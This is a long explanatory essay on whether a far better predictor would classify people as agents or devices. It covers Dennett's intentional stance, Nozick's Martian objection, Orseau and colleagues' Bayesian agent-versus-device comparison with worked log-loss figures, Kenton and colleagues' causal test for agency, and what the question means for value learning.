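# Would a far more capable predictor classify humans as devices rather than agents?

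## What it means to call a person an agent or a device

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts towards goals. People are the standard example and rocks the standard counterexample. Thermostats and chess programs fall somewhere in between, and there is no universally accepted test for agency. One family of definitions makes agency depend on prediction: a system is an agent for an observer when that observer predicts it better by supposing that it has goals than by describing its mechanism. When the observer is human, these definitions classify systems roughly as one would expect. Their implications for people are much less clear when the observer predicts far better than any human can and has easy access to the workings of the brain.

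A householder may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. The engineer who designed it doesn't need to, because she can predict everything it will do from what the sensor does at each temperature and when the switch closes. A being that understood human brains as well as the engineer understands the thermostat might not need to think that people want things. If it didn't, would people be devices to it? In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) treated as intolerable the idea that a creature might have beliefs from one observer's point of view and none from a cleverer observer's. He tested the idea by imagining Martian physicists who predict people's behavior from their particles alone.

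### Three stances

Dennett's name for a strategy of prediction is a "stance", and he describes three. An observer who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner is doing this in a small way. The design stance skips the physical make-up and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (Pump the clock full of liquid helium and only the physical stance remains.)

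An observer taking the intentional stance ignores the design as well. They treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its place in the world, and predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it will not take the knight, because doing so would lose it a rook.

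People use the intentional stance on each other all the time, and it nearly always works. It also works a little on things that nobody would call agents. Dennett once met an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground and can be tricked into taking the second-best. The stance even predicts a lectern's behaviour perfectly, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. That is a sensible reason, but it would also exclude humans for a being that already knew what every brain was about to do, since that being would gain nothing from the stance either.

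### Agent hypotheses against device hypotheses

The lectern example illustrates a general point. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that even a broken thermostat, always stuck at 20 degrees, fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this. In their framework, every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, and for any deterministic system there is a goal that its exact behaviour, and no other, best serves. That goal is to do exactly what the system does, with any deviation ruling out success. So we can't distinguish people from lecterns just by showing that a goal fits their behaviour.

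Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis maps inputs, history or internal state directly to behaviour. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it more or less well. The system is an agent for a given observer to the extent that the observer's agent hypotheses predict its behaviour better than the observer's device hypotheses do, with some allowance for each hypothesis's complexity.

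Their informal examples, taken from Dennett, illustrate the comparison. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants" to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, a neural network that maps each board position to a move, is purely reactive and can play at a high level without search. Yet a mechanical description of it is mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words. A system can therefore be entirely mechanical and still count as an agent under this definition.

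Some predictive definitions don't compare the goal hypothesis with a rival. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a measure by MacDermott and colleagues under which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves well. Random moves score lowest and uniquely optimal moves score highest. A cleverer observer with a scan of the mouse's brain would not change that score, because the measure doesn't consider mechanism. Superior predictors are therefore a much more serious problem for definitions that require the goal hypothesis to outperform a mechanistic one than for those that only require it to predict well.

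### Keeping score

Log loss is the usual way to compare probabilistic predictions. If a hypothesis gave probability *p* to what then happened, its loss is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Losses add up over a series of events, and a lower total is better. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms.

Suppose a woman leaves her office every evening and turns left or right, and her home lies to the left. An agent hypothesis ("she wants to go home") gives left a probability of 0.9 each evening. A crude device hypothesis gives left and right 0.5 each. Over ten evenings she turns left nine times and right once:

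- Agent hypothesis: 9 × (−ln 0.9) + (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.95 + 2.30 = 3.25 nats
- Device hypothesis: 10 × (−ln 0.5) ≈ 6.93 nats

The gap of 3.68 nats means that the agent hypothesis assigned those ten evenings about forty times the probability that the device hypothesis did, so the woman is an agent for this observer, given these two hypotheses. Most of the agent hypothesis's loss comes from the one evening it predicted wrongly.

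### Four ways to be a better predictor

"Far more capable" could mean that the observer has more behavioural data, more mechanistic access (information about the system's internal state and workings), more computing power, or better hypotheses about goals. These advantages can favour different classifications, so they don't form a single scale.

After a few hundred evenings, a device hypothesis that only counts past turns will also give left a probability of about 0.9, and the agent hypothesis's lead will stop growing. A different sort of data can make it grow again. If the street to the left closes one day, the goal of getting home predicts a detour, while the count of past turns doesn't. Rohin Shah makes the same point in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two players of noughts and crosses. One searches ahead for the best move and the other looks up its moves in a giant table.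 They play identically under the normal rules, so no number of ordinary games could tell them apart. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searcher still plays perfectly, but the player using the table plays terribly.

Mechanistic access tends to favour device hypotheses, and can do so very quickly. Suppose the observer scans the woman's brain as she puts on her coat, and each evening assigns probability 0.99 to the direction she then takes, including the one turn to the right. The loss over ten evenings is about 0.10 nats, compared with 3.25 for the agent hypothesis. By the comparative definition, the woman is now a device, although she has done nothing differently. But the scan might equally show the observer what she has in mind, which would improve agent hypotheses too.

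The effect of more computing power is harder to predict. An agent hypothesis is often very short to state but takes a lot of computation to use. To predict a move from "She wants to win this chess game", the observer must first work out which moves are good. Simulating her brain also takes a lot of computation, though of a different kind. More computing power helps whichever hypotheses previously took too much computation to run, and those could be agent or device hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues therefore make the classification depend on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently the observer can apply each stance.

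Better hypotheses about a person's goals make an observer more likely to classify her as an agent. Perhaps the woman goes to a bakery to the right of the office when she has run out of bread. An observer who has thought of this, and knows the state of her kitchen, might also give 0.99 to the right answer every evening and so match the scanner. Orseau and colleagues found something similar in a small simulated world, where an object headed for one target and then turned off towards another. When each agent hypothesis had to keep one goal throughout, the device description won. When the goal could change, the agent description won easily on exactly the same path. Some verdicts of "device" may therefore be due more to the observer's poor hypotheses about goals than to a good account of the mechanism.

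### Three claims that often run together

It is a short step from "a good enough predictor could do without goals" to "people are not really agents". At least three claims are in play, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for the others:

- The predictor does not need goals to predict people.
- The predictor does not represent people's goals anywhere.
- People are not agents.

We can test whether the predictor needs goals by removing the agent hypotheses and checking whether its log loss gets worse. This doesn't tell us whether it represents goals, which depends on what is inside the predictor. Many models contain latent variables, quantities that the model infers and uses but never observes directly, and a person's goal could be one of them. A predictor might carry such a variable because it compactly summarises a great deal of behaviour, even if it could have predicted just as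 well without it. The engineer, for example, presumably still knows what temperature the thermostat is set to, even though she can derive everything it does from the circuit diagram.

The claim that people are not agents is a different kind of claim, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about it. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for AI safety researchers, jbkjr (2021) holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and that a system stops looking like one once somebody fully understands its internal mechanics. In a comment there, Shah gives the example that programmers are probably less inclined than other people to anthropomorphise a laptop, because they know how it works. Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that every judgement of agency depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame, including where to draw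 the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective fact about the system. By contrast, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should count the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that it really is an agent. Dennett's own view is similar. He thinks observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

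The most useful point here seems to come from McGregor and colleagues, who say that a mechanical explanation and an explanation in terms of goals can both be true of the same behaviour.

If that is right, a win for the device hypotheses shows which explanation is less demanding for a given observer, and it doesn't refute any claim about what people want. The comparative definition supports only the conclusion that a person is "not an agent for this predictor". To conclude that the person is "not an agent" at all, we would also have to assume that the cleverest observer's verdict is the one that counts, which neither Dennett nor Abel and colleagues would accept.

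### Why value learning depends on the answer

Charlie Steiner defines value learning in *The artificial intentional stance* as getting an AI to know what humans want. The further aim is for the AI to act on that knowledge. One of the main techniques is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a system's behaviour and looks for the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that the system is pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

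Researchers who use the technique assume, rather than learn from the data, that a person pursues goals and does so tolerably well. Orseau and colleagues note that the technique can infer a person's intentions from their actions but does not show whether to treat the system as an agent. Many reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. Abel and colleagues recall from the early papers that a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers have to add assumptions to rule such answers out, such as a preference for simple rewards or a model of how people make mistakes.

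This is harmless as long as the assumption also produces good predictions, but a far more capable predictor might drop it and predict better. A designer who hoped to read what people want from the AI's best model of the world could then find that the model doesn't contain it. For the designer, whether the predictor needs people's goals to make its predictions matters less than whether it represents those goals in some form that another part of the system can use.

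Even a predictor that represents goals must still choose among different descriptions of what a person wants. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner argues that the atoms that make up a person have no single true utility function, that people have desires only at a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is the true one. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. The woman leaving her office may want to be at home or to see her children before they go to bed. Ten ordinary evenings fit both goals equally well, but when the children are staying with their grandmother, an assistant that had settled on the wrong goal would send her to the wrong house.

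## A physicist from Mars predicts a stockbroker

The Martians come from an objection that the philosopher Robert Nozick put to Dennett. Suppose that far more intelligent beings arrive from Mars, and that people are to them what simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict our behavior without the intentional stance, or even the design stance. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles, and they know physics well enough to predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. Dennett grants for the sake of argument that such a predictor is physically possible.

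The Martians would learn no more about people from the intentional stance than we learn about the lectern from it. If people count as believers only because some observer needs the stance to predict them, then we are believers only relative to observers who share our intellectual limitations. Dennett rejects that conclusion and gives several replies, some better than others.

### An order for 500 shares

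In Dennett's example, the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But countless other movements, including those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern, however good its forecast was. He compares the broker's movements to a spark plug, since many different devices would work in the same socket, and someone who doesn't realise this hasn't understood the engine.

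The Martian gave probability 1 to the finger movements that occurred, and so in effect to the order as well. Its log loss is zero, so adding the hypothesis that the broker wants 500 shares can't improve its predictions. But the Martian has missed that the same order would have gone through if the broker had dialled with his other hand, or coughed and started again. A perfect record of one course of events doesn't contain this information.

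The Martian could easily find the pattern, though. Its physics also works for other starting positions, so it can simulate Wall Street again with the broker's hand an inch to the left and see that the ticker tape comes out the same. After enough simulations, it would have one list of movements that place the order and another of movements that don't. A physicist would normally wonder what the movements on each list have in common, and the Martian could work out the answer, so it would miss the pattern only if it never asked.

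A Martian could also find this pattern without finding beliefs. Spark plugs are interchangeable, and we can explain that without attributing desires to them. The Martian could group together all the movements that count as an order and still treat the broker as a device that emits orders when it receives certain sounds from clients. Dennett needs a stronger claim, and he asserts that at certain points in social life, what people do next depends on whether they have a particular belief or desire, and not on their other similarities or differences. If he is right, a Martian that sorted brokers by what they would do at those points would be sorting them by belief and desire, whatever it called the groups.

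Dennett also argues that ignoring detail makes the intentional stance more powerful. We can't use it to predict exactly what a trader will buy, but we may be able to predict with great confidence that he won't buy utilities today. We can also chain such predictions. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and suspend him, that there would be a news conference, and that journalists would write editorials and readers would send letters about them. According to Dennett, no imaginable practical extension of physics or biology could predict that sequence. He is probably right, but the word "practical" limits the claim to observers like us. Nozick's Martians have no practical limits, so they can use physics to predict even the letters.

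### A bet about Mrs Gardner's dinner guest

Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict the same events. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her side of the call. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts from these roughly thirty words that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

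The Martian makes the same prediction, but it has to calculate a huge number of interactions that the Earthling knows nothing about. For example, it has to calculate that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away, where it would otherwise hit another vehicle. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance. The Martian wouldn't understand how the Earthling knew that the man who got out of the car to buy the wine would get back in.

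When Dennett presented this in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in its physics. It would then predict the Earthling's forecast and not be surprised by it. Dennett accepted this but thought the Martian would still be baffled. The forecast would appear in its calculations word by word, like a message on a Ouija board, and the Martian would have no idea how a mechanism so cut off from the car and the shop had produced a true sentence about them.

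This is a better argument than the one about the stockbroker, because it concerns something that actually happened. The Earthling's words matched the car's later movements, and the Martian should want to know why. It can trace the words back through Mrs Gardner and the telephone line to her husband's brain, and trace the car's route back there too. It would then have used physics to find a brain state that led Mr Gardner to arrive with the wine despite everything that happened in traffic. That is a good part of what we mean by an intention.

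Some critics add that the puzzle has little to do with minds. Suppose a rock is rolling down a rugged slope. The Earthling sees nothing for it to get stuck on and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, bump by bump, should find this prediction just as miraculous. If we let the Martian use shortcuts for the rock, we have to allow them for Mr Gardner too, and shortcuts don't necessarily involve beliefs or goals.

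This seems right about the "magic", but a rock rolling down a slope stops if someone builds a wall across it, whereas Mr Gardner takes another road if his usual one is closed and tries the next shop if the first has run out of wine. A shortcut that works for rocks won't predict his detours. A Martian would need one that took account of where he was trying to go, or would have to go back to calculating particles.

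A being that computes effortlessly could easily predict people from their particles. The intentional stance saves computation, which matters a good deal in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), but this being wouldn't benefit from the saving. The telephone contest shows how useful the intentional stance is to an observer who knows little, but it doesn't show that the Martian needs it.

### What the Martians must think of themselves

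Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets against the Earthling is already treating him as someone with beliefs, such as the one he expressed in his forecast, and desires, such as the desire to win, so it could hardly miss them in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggests a fix in which the Earthling learns Martian (a language of modulated X-rays) and competes in disguise. But he takes this flaw to show that beings that observe, theorise, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves and towards anyone whose knowledge they want to share. They can take the physical stance towards the same beings only in addition to the intentional stance.

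Dennett allows that the Martians might fail to recognise us as intentional systems, but he argues that they can't lack the concepts needed to do so. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility of a Martian who understands what a goal is but never attributes one to a person.

A Martian that wants to know whether a bridge is down could compute the answer instead of asking a colleague. If it did ask, it would have to take the colleague's signal as a report of what the colleague believes. The stance is harder for the Martian to avoid when it thinks about itself. Rohin Shah, summarising jbkjr's post for a newsletter, notes that a system usually can't model itself in full detail, so it makes sense for it to use an approximate model with goals in it. A Martian deciding whether to accept a bet can't very well wait for a particle-by-particle forecast of its own decision, so it would still have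 a use for goals when thinking about itself, even if it had none when thinking about us.

Dennett's argument depends on the predictor being a creature that acts and talks to others. In a footnote, he considers "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" that have no use for observing, predicting or communicating, and says he can't see why we would call them intelligent. Perhaps he is right, but he doesn't discuss cases in between, such as a program that takes in brain scans and outputs probabilities. The program predicts, but it doesn't bet or learn from colleagues. Whether we should call it intelligent doesn't affect its log loss, and Dennett's argument gives us little reason to expect it to have a concept of a goal.

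### Did Dennett think that belief was relative?

Readers in AI safety have often taken the Martians to support the view that Nozick raised as an objection. jbkjr writes that if the Martians could predict us without the intentional stance, it seems fair to say that we wouldn't "really" be believers to them, and infers that intentionality is "somewhat observer-relative". Shah writes in his summary that whether something is an agent depends on who is observing it, and that humans may not look like agents to the Martians. He says a system is an agent relative to an observer if the observer's most predictive model of it contains goals and beliefs. Alex Flint, reviewing the same post, thought the real point of Dennett's idea was that there is no fact of the matter about whether anything, including us, is an agent.

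*True Believers* doesn't support this. Dennett asks as a question what jbkjr gives as a conclusion, and in the next paragraph he answers that Martians who didn't also see us as intentional systems would be missing something perfectly objective. He admits that he had sometimes invited the relativist reading and says he now wants to discourage it. On his account, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". The strategy's success is an objective fact, so it would work as well for a Martian who tried it on Mrs Gardner's husband as it does for us.

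Dennett's criterion, as he states it in 1981, therefore doesn't require the goal hypothesis to predict better than a rival, so the Martian's superior physics is irrelevant to it. But his reason for excluding the lectern did involve a comparison, and it fits badly with his answer to Nozick. He might have done better to rely on the word "voluminously". Ascribing beliefs to a lectern yields one prediction, that it will stay where it is, while ascribing them to Mr Gardner yields an enormous number, many about situations he has never been in.

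The relativist reading also has some basis in Dennett's earlier writing. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes him as saying that his definition of intentional systems doesn't say that they really have beliefs and desires, only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. jbkjr's post also says that there are objective patterns in behaviour corresponding to beliefs and desires. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, James McAllister describes a pattern as an objective feature of the data that acquires significance only when an observer picks it out. This helps to locate the disagreement, because Dennett is making a claim about what is there to pick out, while Shah's definition concerns what a particular observer has reason to pick out.

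Shah's definition, which is close to that of Orseau and colleagues, could still be more useful than Dennett's for some purposes. But anyone who concludes from it that people are not agents needs an argument that Dennett doesn't provide.

### Is a pattern in behaviour enough?

The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, raises the opposite objection, that a pattern in behaviour isn't enough to make someone a believer. Dennett had remarked that we could imagine discoveries that would upset what we thought about some "people", for example that they are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich replies that this discovery shouldn't matter on Dennett's definition, because the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behaviour as well as anyone else's, yet we wouldn't count them as believers or moral agents. He concludes that the beliefs we care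 about when we hold people responsible can't be mere computational conveniences and must correspond to something going on in the head. He calls this a hunch and admits that he can't offer much of an argument for it.

Stich holds that a belief is a functional state, defined partly by its role in causing behaviour. If the human brain turned out to have no states of the right kind, there would be no beliefs, however useful it was to talk about them. The Martians in Nozick's story know everything about the brain, so for Stich they would be the observers best placed to discover whether we have beliefs. Dennett expects research to vindicate some version of the idea that beliefs correspond to structures in the brain, but he treats this as a separate empirical question and thinks the pattern in behaviour would be real either way.

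Stich also argues that Dennett's pattern leaves out much of ordinary psychology. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett's intentional system is ideally rational, so it can't be bad at sums. Dennett replies that we start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed, and that where people contradict or deceive themselves there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. But the Martians would predict the boy's mistake along with everything else, so in cases like this their forecast captures something about human thinking that the idealised pattern leaves out.

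According to Stich, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. This brings back a kind of relativity, but one that doesn't depend on predictive skill. A Martian whose reasoning was very unlike ours might be unable to say what we believe, however well or badly it predicted us.

### Changing what actions lead to

Dennett's objective fact, that the intentional stance works well on people, is rather vague. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a criterion that is easier to test. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe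 were wider.

Kenton and colleagues also use the rock to criticise how Orseau and colleagues compare agent and device hypotheses. They object that the comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal rock for an agent. They add that it can do little to separate agents from devices when the behaviour is very simple. If a mouse only ever goes right, "it goes right" is about as short as a description can be, and mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

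Their own example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

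and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter now changes the ice, the cheese or both, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new odds.

| Chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
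| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The third row is the most informative. The cheese is still on the right, but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore head away from it, while one that only had a habit of heading towards cheese would keep going right.

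The experimenter can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake by breaking the links between variables in the model. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. With that link intact, the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is, even though nothing further in the model depends on getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to the cheese's location too, because no choice is better than any other. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use results like these to work out which variable is the decision and which is the goal, without the experimenter having to say in advance that there is an agent.

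A Martian could run this test on the stockbroker inside its own calculations. Suppose the exchange starts processing every buy order as a sell order and every sell order as a buy order. Once the broker knows this, he will say "sell" when he wants General Motors shares, like the mouse that heads away from the cheese. The Martian can predict this as a different set of vocal cord vibrations, without using the word "want", but if it predicts that he will still say "buy", it has made a mistake in its physics. Greater predictive power therefore makes the Martian more certain of the test's result, but doesn't make the broker any less of an agent by this criterion.

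The same test undermines Nozick's comparison between people and thermostats. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, whereas a person in the room would turn it off. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, since its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. An engineer who understands the thermostat completely and a householder who doesn't would both observe the difference between the thermostat's behavior and the person's.

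It also gives a reasonable answer about Stich's puppets. If the Martians change what a puppet's movements lead to, the puppet will adapt, but only because its controller does. If the radio signals are held fixed, the puppet stops adapting. The agent is then the puppet together with its controller, much as the thermostat counts as one only together with its designers.

The results would be less clear for real people than for the mouse. Kenton and colleagues say that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. For example, someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address for a week. The paper's proof that its algorithms recover the correct goals assumes that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation. The boy at the lemonade stand doesn't, so a Martian might well identify him as an agent but be wrong about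 his goals.

It is also hard to say what counts as informing someone. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can become aware of the change, and "aware" already sounds like a term from the intentional stance. For the mouse, they deal with this by repeating the altered arrangement until its behaviour settles. A Martian could do the same with people, without any theory of what people know. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on theirs, also requires that a system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The Martian would have to look for that representation inside the brain.

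A more serious limit is that somebody has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that this choice is a kind of frame, and that describing a system more coarsely or more finely may affect whether the test finds any agents in it. This is central to Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame, since one plausible choice of causal variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The Martians are an extreme case, because if their only variables are the positions of particles, the only rules they can examine are the laws of physics. Those laws don't adapt to anything, so the Martians will find no agents among humans or among themselves. To test the broker, they need variables such as "places an order" and "owns the shares", so they first have to group his possible finger movements in the way Dennett said they might fail to.

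This relativity differs from the one Nozick had in mind because it depends on which variables the observer asks about rather than on how clever the observer is. A human experimenter who chose the same variables as the Martians and ran the same tests on the broker would get the same answer, though more slowly.

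## A Bayesian observer watches a triangle in a grid

Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device hypotheses, unlike Kenton and colleagues' causal test, depends on what the observer already knows. The comparison is precise enough for a computer to run, so we can improve the observer by a known amount and work out when it would start classifying an agent as a device.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

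At each step, the system takes in an observation and makes a move, and the observer sees both. The observer starts with a set of device hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible next move based on the history so far. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The observer predicts using the weighted average of these probabilities, called a mixture. After every move, Bayes' rule increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it well.

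A mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of 1/4, the excess is at most 1.39 nats, however long the observer watches.

The observer also has a mixture of agent hypotheses, each combining a goal with an error rate ε. It works out which moves are best for the goal, then predicts that the system will make one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Equally good moves get equal probability. The observer doesn't know ε in advance, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1, and then over the goals.

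This allows for mistakes but penalizes them. Suppose there are four possible moves at each step, only one of them is best, and the system makes the best move ten times out of ten. Averaging over ε gives that sequence a probability of 1/11, a loss of 2.40 nats. With one mistake, the probability falls to 1/330 and the loss rises to 5.80 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of 10 × ln 4 = 13.86 nats in both cases, so a system that makes one mistake in ten moves still looks very much like an agent.

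Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half and assume that there is no third possibility. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

where *G* is the probability that the agent mixture gave to the moves the system made, and *D* is the probability that the device mixture gave to them. Since the priors are equal, the odds depend only on the difference in log loss. A lead of 2.3 nats means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 2.3 nats multiplies the odds by ten. (The paper also defines universal versions of both mixtures, which contain every computable hypothesis, but the experiments use much smaller ones.)

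### Four balloons and some walls

The system in the experiments is a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The grid also contains four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) that don't move. The experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the observer judges the path without knowing what produced it.

The agent mixture contains only four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. The observer has a map and can work out the best moves towards each balloon from every square.

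A device, by contrast, reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts, and a device is a table that assigns a move to each of them. One table, for example, moves the triangle straight ahead until it meets a wall and then turns it. There are 4²⁴ such tables, or more than 10¹⁴. Devices can make mistakes too.

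The observer can calculate the device mixture's predictions without going through the tables one by one. In a new context, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all *n* previous visits to a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4), which is 0.7 after six visits.

These are the losses in nats, with the odds that follow from them:

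| Path | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, by hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, by about 944 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, by about 12 to 1 |

Guessing at random loses ln 4 = 1.39 nats per move, or 34.66 nats over the 25 steps that the triangle ran in circles. The agent mixture lost more than that because none of the four goals gives any reason to go in circles. The device mixture lost 18.01 nats, mostly while learning the rule. If the triangle turned at every step, it would have been in each of four contexts about six times, and the mixture would lose about 18 nats in total learning one move in each.

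The two agent verdicts are more surprising. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it is an agent are about a hundred times higher than for the triangle that went straight to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The direct route to the magenta balloon is also fairly easy to describe as the behavior of a device. So the odds measure how much evidence the path provides against these particular devices, not how rational the triangle is.

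The triangle's classification as a "device" on the random path means little. Guessing would have lost 138.63 nats over the 100 steps, and both mixtures lost more. The observer chose "device" only because it had to pick one of two bad descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues also tried a path on which the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall, and again got the verdict "device". (They give the gap between the two losses as 17.24 nats, but the losses differ by 25.46.) They argue that a simple reactive rule explains this path without intentions, though they admit it is tempting to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". They may be right, but the experiment can't settle the question, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

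### A device hypothesis that is always right

Now suppose a program moves the triangle and a stronger observer can read the program. The observer gains one new device hypothesis, which predicts every step to the magenta balloon with certainty and so has a loss of zero. We can use Orseau and colleagues' figures to calculate how much prior weight this hypothesis needs to change the verdict, though they don't do so themselves.

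Give the new hypothesis a weight of *w* within the device mixture, and scale down the old device hypotheses to share the remaining 1 − *w*. The two mixtures then give the path these probabilities:

- Device mixture: *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × e^(−18.16)
- Agent mixture: e^(−11.31) ≈ 0.0000122

The old devices contribute only about 0.000000013, which we can ignore. The verdict therefore changes from agent to device once *w* is more than about 0.0000122, or 1 in 82,000. If the observer gives the new hypothesis a weight of just 1 in 100, the odds change from 944 to 1 in favour of "agent" to about 800 to 1 in favour of "device", although the triangle has made the same moves.

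A weaker observer could also write down a list of moves and call it a device hypothesis. But there are about a trillion possible lists of 20 moves, so without a reason to prefer any of them, it could give the right one a prior weight of only about one in a trillion. It can't write the list after watching the triangle, because it has to set the prior weights first. An observer who has read the program can give the right list half the weight from the start, and this higher prior weight is how mechanistic access changes the verdict.

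The program reader doesn't have to be perfect either. If its hypothesis gave each of 20 moves a probability of 0.9, it would lose 2.11 nats, and the weight it needed would rise only to about 1 in 10,000. Watching for longer lowers the required weight, as long as the agent mixture keeps losing nats at each step. On the roundabout route to the blue balloon, a perfect device hypothesis would need a weight of only about 1 in 10³¹.

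More data could have the same effect without any access to the program. Suppose the triangle repeats the same trip to the magenta balloon, and we allow devices to react to the triangle's position. After 20 trips, a table that records the move made in each square would give the usual move a probability of 0.875. Where two moves are equally good, the agent hypotheses still give each a probability of at most one half, so they lose at least 0.69 nats in each such square on every trip. The table eventually becomes more probable than the agent hypotheses.

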